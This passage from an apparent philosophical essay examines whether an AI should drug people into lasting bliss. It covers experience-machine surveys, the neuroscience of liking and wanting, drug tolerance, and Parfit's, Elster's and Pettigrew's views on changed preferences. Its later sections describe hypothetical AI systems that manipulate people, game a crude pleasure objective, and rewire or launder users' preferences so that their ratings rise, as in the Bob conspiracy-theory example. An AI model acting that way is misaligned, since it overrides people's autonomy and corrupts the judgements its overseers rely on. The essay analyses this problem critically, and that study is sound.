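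Status quo bias predicts the same result, because the pill changes less of a person's life. Familiarity does too, since millions of people take pills every day and nobody has spent two years in a tank with electrodes attached to their head. The comparison changes all these things at once, so we can't tell from the 24-point difference which of them mattered.

People's responses to the pill are more useful as evidence about drugs than about hedonism. Buscicchi thinks we shouldn't compare the pill with the machine, because the pill doesn't make people give up reality. Yet 47 per cent refused the pill, even though they could have kept the real world and enjoyed it more. Some may have worried about side effects or addiction, and others may have agreed with Nozick that happiness should be a response to something.

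The functioning pill is useful for asking what people dislike about drugs. Suppose a woman would take a pill that made her more alert and patient, but not one that only made her cheerful. She can't object to pills as such, or to changing her brain. She probably wants to do more with her life and expects pleasure to follow. Offering people such pills would help explain their answers about the drugged world, where people feel pleasure but can do almost nothing.

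### Do philosophers answer better?

If students misread the story, professional philosophers may be better people to ask. *PhilPapers*, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* report that 13 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would enter the experience machine or leaned that way, 77 per cent would not, and the rest gave some other answer. The share who would enter is very close to the 16 per cent among Weijers's first-year students.

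In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers later wondered whether they should have asked if it would be rational to enter the machine. They had also left philosophers to fill in its details for themselves. So the 77 per cent who would stay out must include people who believe that the machine would be better for them but would refuse for the sake of their children.

Guido Löhr (2018) tested whether philosophers are better than lay people at ignoring irrelevant details. He gave both groups several versions of the story. The philosophers' answers varied between versions and were only slightly more consistent than the lay people's. According to Buscicchi, among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the lay people gave reasons that ignored or added to the stipulations. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", though Nozick had said that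 everyone else could plug in too.

This is good evidence that people with philosophy degrees still worry about their families when they consider the machine. It is less clear that the philosophers were making a mistake. The one with the husband and son broke the rules of the thought experiment, but may have truthfully described what they would do. Some changes of mind between versions are also reasonable. Somebody who wouldn't enter the machine herself may think that Boris should because most of the worst moments of his life happened in reality.

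Many philosophers first read about the experience machine in a textbook that presented it as a refutation of hedonism, so they knew the expected answer before they had thought about the question. Buscicchi suggests that this adds another bias. If he is right, the philosophers' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests, and their training gives us no reason to dismiss the students' answers.

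### From an offer to a pump

The survey closest to the drugged world is K. Inglis's, published in 2021. She asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure like a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

Inglis took this as evidence against hedonism about well-being. Buscicchi doubts it, since a question about everybody can lead people to think about morality rather than about what is good for each person. The students may also have found the idea of the machine boring or disgusting, and so failed to imagine how good it would feel. Both objections seem right, but they matter less if the question is whether people want a drugged world, because these students overwhelmingly did not, whatever their reasons. This is only one study, though, and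 Buscicchi thinks we need more before drawing firm conclusions.

The other surveys offered people something better than Joan's pump. Even the experience pill lets people go about their day, so we can't assume that the 53 per cent who accepted it would also accept lying in bed for thirty years.

The respondents also had a choice about whether to take the pill. If a thousand people in Joan's town gave the same answers, 530 would take it and 470 would refuse. Even if a hedonist showed that many of the 470 were biased or had misunderstood the offer, they would still have refused. The 530 would not have agreed to anything either, since they would only have filled in a questionnaire about an imaginary pill.

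None of these studies asked people how they would feel about an AI that controlled the supply and that nobody could turn off. Weijers's stories rule out the danger by assuming that the machines always work perfectly. That assumption is sensible in a test of hedonism, where worry about breakdowns is a distraction, but in Joan's town that worry would be one of the best reasons to refuse. The students who wouldn't accept that the machine was safe didn't follow the terms of the thought experiment, but their doubts would be useful in deciding whether to build a real one.

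Some of the stories did include permanence. Weijers's 2018 offer was for life, and 42 per cent still thought it best to accept. It is more worrying that 68 per cent accepted once their families had gone. If those answers are any guide, people's willingness to go on the pump would depend on how many others had already gone. An AI that needed Joan's agreement might be able to get it without lying to her or threatening her, by putting her daughter on the pump first.

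## Can a drug produce lasting pleasure?

Most of the surveys told people that the machine or pill would work, and Joan's story assumes the same about the pump, which keeps her at +8 for decades. No existing drug can do that, and dopamine, the drug in Marcus's phrase, would be an especially bad choice. Hospitals use dopamine drips to support the blood pressure of very ill patients, and the patients don't enjoy them, because hardly any dopamine passes from the blood into the brain. Even if an AI got dopamine into Joan's brain, the drug might make her want things more without making her enjoy them.

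### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure felt in a reward, from *wanting*, the drive to get it. They usually go together, as when someone wants a cup of tea and enjoys drinking it. But a smoker may crave a cigarette that she hardly expects to enjoy, and someone may enjoy a song on the radio that she had no wish to hear.

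A rat can't describe its pleasure, so Berridge studies its face. Rats, monkeys and human babies make similar movements when they taste something sweet, and different ones when it's bitter. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, ran sugar water into rats' mouths through a small tube, so the rats didn't have to want it or do anything to get it. They went through video of the rats frame by frame, counting rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking as liking, and gaping and head shaking as disgust.

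These faces may not always come with a feeling. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, a review, rats without a working forebrain make them in response to sweetness, and so do babies born without most of their forebrain. The babies may feel nothing. Still, if a drug makes a healthy rat react to weak sugar water as it normally reacts to something much sweeter, it is a good candidate for increasing pleasure.

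Experiments on animals' reactions to taste suggest that dopamine does not produce pleasure. In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but their faces still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues reported the opposite experiment, in mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the spaces between their brain cells. These mice went more directly to a sweet reward, with fewer distractions, but showed no more liking when they tasted it.

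*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, describes similar evidence from human studies that reduced dopamine through diet or blocked its effects with drugs. The participants wanted less food, cocaine or heroin, but didn't rate it as less enjoyable.

Repeated drug use can separate wanting from liking even further. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that in vulnerable people, repeated, intermittent use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug. The sight of a syringe can then cause intense wanting years after someone quits, even if the drug's pleasure stayed the same or declined. Joan's pump runs continuously, so she might avoid this effect but have more trouble with tolerance.

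Other researchers doubt that the theory applies to opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine and heroin. In one brain-scan study, heroin gave long-term users a high without any detectable release of dopamine. In another, morphine changed the scanner's measure of dopamine by 8 to 9 per cent, and people with a larger change reported less of a high. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans are insensitive, since a 10 per cent change in the measure can reflect a fivefold rise in dopamine. This dispute is about what drives addiction, and neither side needs to claim that dopamine makes heroin feel good.

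### Hotspots

*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) attributes wanting to a large brain system, and liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" within it. The right chemical signal in a hotspot makes a pleasant experience more pleasant. One hotspot, in a rat's nucleus accumbens, has a volume of about a cubic millimetre.

Peciña and Berridge found the hotspot by using a drug to stimulate opioid receptors, which respond to the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, at many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that stimulation in the hotspot tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar. Stimulation in a "coldspot" further back reduced them, and stimulation elsewhere made no difference. But the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever the receptors were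 stimulated, even in the coldspot. Judging the rats' pleasure by their appetite would therefore have wrongly suggested that the drug increased it everywhere.

The hotspot Murata and Berridge found in 2026 is in the olfactory tubercle, a nearby region that receives information about smells. They injected three chemicals there, including one that acts on opioid receptors, in 13 rats. Liking reactions to weak sugar water rose to between 173 and 198 per cent of their level after an inactive injection. When they injected the same chemicals slightly to the side in 12 other rats, no chemical increased liking, and the opioid reduced it to 61 per cent.

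None of the chemicals produced these reactions before the sugar arrived, so the rats needed both the drug and the taste. The "pleasure gloss" that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined also needs a sensation to apply to. If people's brains work in the same way, a drug like this would add a lot to the pleasure of eating a good lunch. It might do much less for Joan, who has little to enjoy except being turned over, and the AI might have to supply cake and music as well. But heroin seems to give people a rush without a sweet taste, and a test based on taste could easily miss a pleasure unrelated to food.

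*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting circuit as robust, and suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. If so, an AI experimenting with people's brains would probably find it easier to make them crave something than enjoy it.

### Music and money

The strongest evidence that dopamine contributes to pleasure comes from music. Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, on separate days. People enjoyed music more on levodopa and less on risperidone. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a 2022 review, cites this as evidence that dopamine helps to cause musical pleasure.

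Risperidone also blocks some serotonin receptors, so its effect might not have involved dopamine, but that wouldn't explain levodopa's effect. A better defence of Berridge is that much of the pleasure of music lies in anticipation, and a listener who wants the next chord more may also enjoy it more when it comes. That is plausible, but it implies that wanting can be part of a pleasure. *Music Enjoyment in Hearing Loss*, a review from September 2026, also cites a scanning study in which listeners released dopamine at the emotional peaks of a piece. This fits either explanation, since the dopamine might cause the pleasure or only accompany it.

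The evidence on opioids in people is also mixed. In *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* (2025), researchers gave people the opioid fentanyl while they played for money in a brain scanner. The drug didn't change brain responses linked to wanting or liking the money. The researchers suspect that small sums of money don't engage the brain's opioid system, and suggest testing food, sex or company instead. If they are right, a drug that makes sugar taste better may not improve every other pleasure.

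Two papers from 2026 describe wanting and liking as partly separate. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* calls them "not completely independent", because we often want things that we have liked before. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* describes their circuits as overlapping but distinct. The 2025 review of emotion goes further, and treats cases where we want something without liking it, or like it without wanting it, as departures from the norm that often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is reassuring about ordinary life, but the AI in Joan's story would interfere artificially with everybody's brain all day.

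### Rats at the lever

The idea that the brain has a pleasure centre goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever to switch on the current. They called the effect "positive reinforcement", which strictly means only that the rats did more of whatever produced the current, but other people soon started calling it pleasure.

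In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that when the pedal did nothing, a rat used to the box pressed it about five times an hour or less. When the pedal sent current to the back of the hypothalamus, rates of about 5,000 an hour were common. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and resumed at the same rate when it woke.

Olds considered whether this was only a compulsion that came from sitting in a small box with a pedal. To test this, he put rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end and timed their first run each day, before they had received any current. Their average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. In another experiment, rats crossed a floor that shocked them, and they put up with far more pain to reach the current than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would to reach food.

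These experiments show that the rats remembered the current and went looking for it. But an addict may also cross town for a drug she no longer enjoys. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle* explains that researchers have since reinterpreted such behaviour as wanting, which need not involve liking. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested wanting and liking separately in rats that ate greedily when current reached the hypothalamus. While the current was on, the rats' faces showed no more liking for the taste of sugar than when it was off, and if anything more disgust.

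### People at the button

People should provide better evidence than animals because they can describe how electrical stimulation of the brain feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into psychiatric patients' brains in the 1950s, and later gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. His 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One, who had narcolepsy, pressed partly to stay awake. The other most often chose a button that made him feel he was about to remember something, which frustrated him because he never did.

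Heath's most famous patient was B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath used the electrodes to treat him and also to try to make him heterosexual, which was a disgraceful thing to do to a vulnerable patient. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* says B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Gizmodo gives the number as 850.

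Accounts of what B-19 felt also conflict. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say that he reported pleasure, euphoria and relaxation. But the BBC's *The science of addiction* says that he "expressed no delight". According to Gizmodo, Berridge reviewed the records and doubted that the pressing was a sign of pleasure. Moan and Heath were there, but they wanted the treatment to work, and B-19 depended on them for his care. He probably felt something pleasant, but much less than 1,500 presses would suggest.

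*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports a case that is easier to interpret. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and found that it also gave her erotic sensations. At worst she used it all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. The case history, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), says that she developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial and often tampered with the device to get more out of it. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. In the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and did almost nothing.

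This woman did feel pleasure, at least early on, so wanting alone can't explain her behaviour. But she kept turning the dial when it was making her miserable, and she asked other people to stop her. An AI that measured its success by how often she turned the dial would have rated the result highly despite her misery.

Electrical stimulation can also make people feel wonderful without any sign of compulsion. The British Psychological Society describes a patient who felt bliss when doctors stimulated her brain, and links the case to the anterior insula, which is also active when people report intense love or joy. The feeling lasted only for a brief medical test, so we can't tell from it whether anyone could feel that way for a year.

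### Why the pleasure fades

Suppose the AI finds a drug that lifts Joan from +2 to +8. If it works like an existing opioid, her brain will adapt to it. Receptors that the drug keeps stimulating respond less, and cells remove some of these receptors from their surface. Other processes inside the cells speed up to offset the drug's effects. This adaptation is called *tolerance*, and it makes the same dose less and less effective.

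In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that something similar happens to feelings in general. On their theory, a strong feeling sets off an opposing process that pulls us back towards neutral. This process starts later than the feeling, takes longer to fade and grows stronger with repetition. Their example was parachutists, who are terrified on their first jumps and stunned when they land. After many jumps they are only a little anxious beforehand, and feel elated for hours afterwards. A drug user goes through this in reverse. At first she feels intense pleasure with a mild after-effect, but later she gets little pleasure from the drug and feels dreadful without it.

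George Koob and Michel Le Moal added in the late 1990s that heavy use lowers the baseline. The brain's reward circuits become less responsive and its stress systems more active, so the user feels worse than she used to, even apart from the drug's after-effect. She then needs the drug to feel as she once did without it.

In an invented example, the drug always adds 6 points to Joan's baseline of +2. The opposing process grows until it takes away 5 points, and then her baseline drops to 0.

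| | Joan on the pump | Joan if the pump stops | Total for a day on the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +8 | +2 | 192 |
| After the opposing process grows | +3 | −3 | 72 |
| After her baseline falls too | +1 | −5 | 24 |

Her free days were worth 32, so by the third row a hedonist should think the pump has made her life worse. But the AI would have a strong reason to keep it running, because without it she would immediately drop to −5 and might take a long time to recover. The AI could raise her dose, but with opioids, people become tolerant to the euphoria faster than to the effect on breathing, so the extra pleasure would come with a growing risk of killing her.

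In 2002 Serge Ahmed, Koob and colleagues found evidence of a falling baseline in rats. Rats that could take cocaine for six hours a day took increasing amounts, and needed an increasingly strong current before they would work for brain stimulation. Rats with one hour a day showed neither change. The usual interpretation is that the first group's capacity for reward had declined. But if working for the current measures wanting rather than pleasure, the experiment can't show that the rats' pleasure had declined.

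It is also unclear how this fits with the theory that drugs make people want more. Robinson and Berridge answer that tolerance and withdrawal are strongest soon after drug use, and can hide the heightened wanting until days or weeks later. So an addict might first feel awful without the drug, and then still crave it after the withdrawal has passed.

### Drugs that nobody has invented

A superintelligent AI would not have to use an existing drug. Particular cells and molecules cause tolerance, so the AI might be able to block it. It might also target only the brain's pleasure hotspots, or alter people's genes so that their brains produced the pleasure without a drug.

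One of Olds's rats responded to the current in the same way every day for eight months, so a reward doesn't always wear off. But this is now interpreted as evidence that wanting can last, and the AI needs liking to last. Blocking tolerance might also be dangerous, because a brain whose cells couldn't adapt to constant stimulation might stop working properly in other ways. We can't assume that a superintelligence would find a solution, because it could do only what is physically possible, and its intelligence is no evidence about whether permanent bliss is possible.

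Better evidence comes from people who are much happier than others for most of their lives, despite the usual share of bad luck. A human brain can evidently sustain a mood well above average for decades. Twin studies attribute roughly a third of the variation in people's well-being to genetic differences. Pearce's programme relies on these unusually happy people, but most of them have ordinary amounts of pain and worry.

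### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, feels very little pain or anxiety. At 66, she needed hardly any pain relief after a hand operation that most people find very painful afterwards. Her anaesthetist referred her to specialists, and in 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described her in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She told them that she had often burned herself on the stove and noticed only when she smelled her skin burning.

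They found that Cameron has a fairly common variant of a gene called FAAH and is also missing a nearby stretch of DNA, a loss that seems to reduce the gene's activity. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, and her blood contains unusually high levels of it. This fits the research on hotspots, since *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that chemicals of this kind increase liking in part of the rat's nucleus accumbens.

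Cameron has had a career, a marriage and two children. She has always thought of herself as happy-go-lucky and didn't know she was unusual until her sixties. Her life is a counterexample to the claim that a person needs a normal amount of anxiety to get anything done, and it is much closer to Pearce's ideal than to Joan's day on the pump.

One case can't support much more than that. Having little pain or anxiety isn't the same as feeling intense pleasure, and nothing in the reports suggests that Cameron usually feels +8. She has had her variants since conception, so her brain developed with them, whereas the AI would be altering adults. Researchers also noticed her because she was doing well. They would probably never have heard of someone with the same variants who died young from an injury she didn't feel. Cameron herself is forgetful, and had serious hip damage before anyone realised something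 was wrong.

Drug companies have tried to imitate part of this effect. Pfizer developed a drug that almost completely blocked the FAAH enzyme and raised people's anandamide, but in a trial published in 2012 it relieved knee arthritis pain no better than a placebo. The trial lasted only a few weeks and measured pain, not happiness. Still, the result suggests that copying one chemical change in an adult may not reproduce the effects of Cameron's genes over her lifetime.

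### Craving without pleasure

An AI with a crude pleasure objective might not produce pleasure at all, let alone make it last. Its designers might have read that dopamine is the pleasure chemical and told it to maximise dopamine activity, or they might have measured pleasure by how hard people would work for more of a drug. Either goal could lead the AI to produce wanting without pleasure. Joan would lie awake longing for the next pulse from the pump and feel no better when it came. Unlike Portenoy's patient, she could not ask her family to take the control away. If she averaged −1 an hour, her day would total −24, but the AI would still record that it was meeting its goal.

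Hedonists should think this a terrible outcome. An AI's skill at reaching its goal isn't enough to defend the drugged world, because the goal has to track felt pleasure, and nobody yet knows how to measure that reliably in a person who can't or won't describe it. The facial expressions that Berridge counts are probably the best measure we have for rats, but an AI could produce them without the pleasure, just as it could produce smiles.

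Nothing we know about the brain rules out lasting pleasure. Researchers can already double or triple a rat's liking for sugar, at least briefly, and some people stay happy for a lifetime without trying. Tolerance is a serious obstacle for the drugs we have, but it isn't inevitable. So someone who rejects the drugged world only because the bliss would wear off should accept it if the AI could make the bliss last.

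## Whose judgement counts, before the drug or after it?

Suppose the AI solves the problem of tolerance and Joan's bliss lasts. She made her refusal clear by hiding from the machines for two days, but a month later she would say the pump was the best thing that ever happened to her. Tännsjö's carpenter also thanked the friend who had drugged his birthday cake.

A strict hedonist can ignore both the hiding and the thanks, because on that view pleasure makes Joan's life good whatever she thinks of it. An AI that judges its actions by people's approval can get that approval by changing the people, which is a problem for the many others who would like to settle the matter by asking those affected.

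### Counting the ratings

Suppose people rate each world out of 10, and that the drug changes their ratings like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Free world | Drugged world |
|---|---|---|
| Undrugged people | 8 | 2 |
| Drugged people | 3 | 10 |

Before the drug, people rate the free world 8 and the drugged world 2, so an AI that follows their judgement at that point leaves them alone. After the drug, they rate the free world 3 and the drugged world 10, so an AI that follows their later judgement drugs them. An AI might instead try to make people as satisfied as possible with whichever world they end up in. It would then compare the 8 that undrugged people give the free world with the 10 that drugged people give the drugged world, and it would drug everyone.

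An AI that maximises how satisfied people will be after it acts ignores how undrugged people rate the drugged world. It would choose that world even if every undrugged person opposed the drug and rated the drugged world at minus a thousand. The rule sounds fair because people judge only the world they actually live in.

Following the later judgement has a stranger defect, because that judgement depends on what the AI does. If it drugs people, they will be glad it did, and if it leaves them alone, they will be glad of that instead. The English philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, describes the same problem in choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would never regret either choice. If his lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the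 other, which is impossible.

Parfit's solution is to compare how glad he would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of *King Lear*, he should stay at home. In the table, drugged people prefer their own world by 7 points and undrugged people prefer theirs by 6, so this solution slightly favours the drug, and it would favour a stronger drug by more. But in Parfit's example a man is choosing how to spend his own evening, and nobody is altering how glad he would be.

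### An injection every morning

Parfit also asks the reader to imagine that someone offers to improve her life by giving her an addictive drug. After the first injection, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire isn't unpleasant unless she has to wait more than an hour, and she will always have plenty of the drug. The injections aren't pleasant. She will spend the rest of each day as she does now.

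A *summative* desire theory adds up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the unsatisfied ones, giving stronger desires more weight. Suppose her morning desire for the injection has a strength of 9 and her wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. She gains 7 points a day, or 2,555 a year, so the theory implies that the injections have greatly improved her life. Parfit finds this implausible, and Silverstein's smokers suggest that he is right.

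We can't ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have, because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop. Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a large part of it. Before the first injection, the reader would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards she would prefer to stop being one, so by this standard the injections make her life worse.

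This is a strong argument against giving people desires just to satisfy them. It does less to settle Joan's case. Parfit's drug gives no pleasure, so a hedonist can agree with everything he says about it. He also stipulates that the addict always regrets her addiction, whereas Joan's global preference changes along with everything else. (Some real addicts may be more like Joan. Savulescu and Foddy, in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, hold that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire.)

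### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their options are restricted. He asked why anyone planning a fair society should count the fox as satisfied. He distinguished the fox, who doesn't know what has happened to him, from someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as a Stoic might.

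The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They weren't angry, because they knew of no other way to live. After a government programme told them about their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their satisfaction had fallen, but it would be absurd to say the programme had harmed them. Nussbaum therefore thinks governments should look at what people are able to do and be, not just how satisfied they are.

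Joan's preference is adaptive in a more extreme way than that of the fox, whose mind nobody had altered. The machines took away her bus, her daughter's company and any wish to have them back.

One objection is that this way of thinking disrespects people who are content. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised it on behalf of disabled people, because others often dismiss their satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. A deaf woman who says she is glad to be deaf may have thought about it far more than the person who pities her. Everybody's preferences adapt to some extent. Most short men, for example, don't long to play professional basketball. If adaptation were enough to discredit a preference, we could override almost anyone's.

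Nussbaum can answer part of this objection, because she wants governments to give people options without forcing anyone to use them. Someone with plenty of food can still fast. The women in Andhra Pradesh could have ignored the health worker, and the deaf woman can learn about other ways of living, argue with her critics and still hold her view. Respecting her means taking her arguments seriously, but Joan has none. The kindest way to treat Joan's contentment as an opinion would be to wake her and ask her about it.

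### Changes we are glad of

The simplest answer is to give the undrugged Joan a veto, but a veto for the earlier self can also block changes for the better. A man who grew up among racists might have been disgusted at eighteen to learn whom he would marry, and at forty be ashamed of what he used to think. If his earlier self had had a veto, he would still be a racist. A seven-year-old may hate learning to read, and a heavy drinker may see no point in a life without drink. We usually accept the results of education, therapy and recovery from addiction, partly because people are glad of them afterwards.

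Even without a drug, being glad of a choice afterwards can mislead someone about whether it was wise. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, questions the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A girl who has a baby at fourteen may love her son so much that at thirty she can't wish she had waited, though waiting might still have been wiser. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what mothers tell her, and considers the objection that those mothers may just be glad their own children exist.

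A mother's gladness is at least about a particular person, but Joan's drug makes her delighted by everything, so her approval of it is almost worthless as evidence.

Joan's refusal isn't perfect evidence either. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say it is marvellous, but you can't know what it is like until you become one, and by then you will care about different things. Similarly, Joan has never felt +8 all day, so her rating of 2 is partly a guess.

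The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks we can still choose rationally in such cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes averaging the values of a person's different selves, with a weight for each. If Joan's drugged self has a weight of *w* and her undrugged self has the rest, the two worlds score:

- drugged world: 2(1 − *w*) + 10*w*
- free world: 8(1 − *w*) + 3*w*

The drugged world scores higher once *w* is more than 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

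The answer depends on how much weight each self gets, which Pettigrew leaves largely to the person deciding. Suppose we weight each self by the number of years it lives. Joan, who is fifty-two, would have to spend almost forty-five years on the pump before her drugged self had enough weight to justify drugging her. A child of seven would need only a little over six years. Weighting by years therefore favours drugging people young, which seems a good reason to reject that weighting.

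Another difficulty is that even sensible weights may lead to inconsistent plans if people reconsider them at every decision (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). Joan might plan to spend one year on the pump and then come off it, but a year later she would give nearly all the weight to the self that wants to stay on it.

### What makes a change legitimate

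Perhaps neither Joan's judgement should automatically override the other's, and we should ask how one Joan became the other. Carroll and colleagues describe two proposals about *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the people it affects later judge themselves better off. The pump passes this test. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests asking whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it. The pump fails this stricter test, but so does treating a drinker who doesn't want treatment.

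Another idea is that good changes work through reasons, but this doesn't reliably separate them from bad ones. It does explain the difference between the racist, who drew the right conclusion after meeting people who were nothing like his family's description of them, and Joan, whose drug gives her nothing to draw a conclusion from. But plenty of harmless changes don't work through reasons. A man's gloom may lift after a week of sunshine, and nobody thinks his new plans are illegitimate. An AI can also use reasons to manipulate people, by telling them only the true facts that make the pump sound attractive.

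A defender of the pump could say that it gives Joan one very good reason to approve of it, because she now knows how the drug feels. We could test this by letting the drug wear off and asking her again. Elster suggested a similar test. Someone who prefers the city only while she lives there, and the country again as soon as she moves back, has probably just got used to each place. What we learn from experience usually survives a change of circumstances. If Joan were sober, remembered everything and still wanted to go back on the drug, her approval would deserve much more weight. We would have to wait until any craving had passed, because Portenoy's patient kept demanding her dial back even while it was making her miserable.

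This test requires the change to be reversible, but reversibility doesn't make a change legitimate. Someone who slips a mood-lifting drug into a colleague's coffee wrongs her even if it wears off the same day. Learning to read is very hard to reverse, yet it is almost always good.

Consent at the start is more important, at least for adults. But it has to cover the eventual result as well as the next step. Suppose the AI offers Joan a mild tonic that also makes her slightly keener on tonics. She accepts, and a month later she accepts a stronger one. After a hundred such steps she is on the pump. She agreed to each step, but at the start she would have refused the last one. And if Paul is right, Joan can't fully understand what being on the pump is like until she is on it.

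Earlier consent can also bind someone for too long. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice is in poor health and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. If she is just hungry, the assistant should probably refuse. If she has thought it over and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals than live to ninety, it should probably order the burger. The assistant can't tell which is true from her earlier consent alone.

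We make exceptions to each of these marks, so none is enough alone. But the exceptions do little to justify what the machines do. A child who learns to read against her will is given reasons as she learns, and can later use what she has learned to criticise her teachers. Joan's change bypasses her reasons, can't be reversed and began without her consent.

### An AI that can change its judges

Muehlhauser and Helm also considered an AI that maximises the satisfaction of people's desires. They think it would probably rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, because people's preferences are often incoherent and often conflict with other people's. If Joan prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no drink will satisfy her, but a small change to her brain would. Two candidates can't both be mayor, but the AI could satisfy both by making them want only to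 lie on the ground.

The philosopher David Chalmers warned in 2010 against an AI that ensures "our values are fulfilled by changing our values". His warning applies even if the AI changes them without brain surgery. Mitelut and colleagues raised a similar worry about an AI that gradually makes people easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve its users while slowly shifting their wishes towards its own ends.

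Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem, in which a person's state of mind determines how they rate the AI's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind. In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. But if the AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

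Suppose the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10, or 20, and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100, or 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him the theories scores 100. So an AI that plans at least three steps ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, only because doing so gives a higher total.

We might tell the AI to use only Bob's first ratings. That protects him if the AI meets him early enough. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will try to make him one again if he ever recovers. Following people's first wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

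Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules in all. Here they are applied to Joan, using the ratings from the start of this section once a year and assuming the drug changes them after the first year.

| What the AI goes by | What it does to Joan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's rating, from Joan as she is that year | Drugs her if it plans more than four years ahead | It can gain by changing people |
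| Her final rating of the whole period | Drugs her | Her earlier views count for nothing |
| Her first rating | Leaves her alone | It can lock in whatever she thought first |
| The ratings she would have come to without the AI | Leaves her alone | It can't help her do better than that |
| Each year's rating, with all influence on her forbidden | Leaves her alone | It may be unable to do anything useful |
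| Her present rating, with no planning ahead | Leaves her alone | Short-term tricks such as clickbait still work |
| One rating chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Only what every possible Joan finds at least as good as inaction | Leaves her alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

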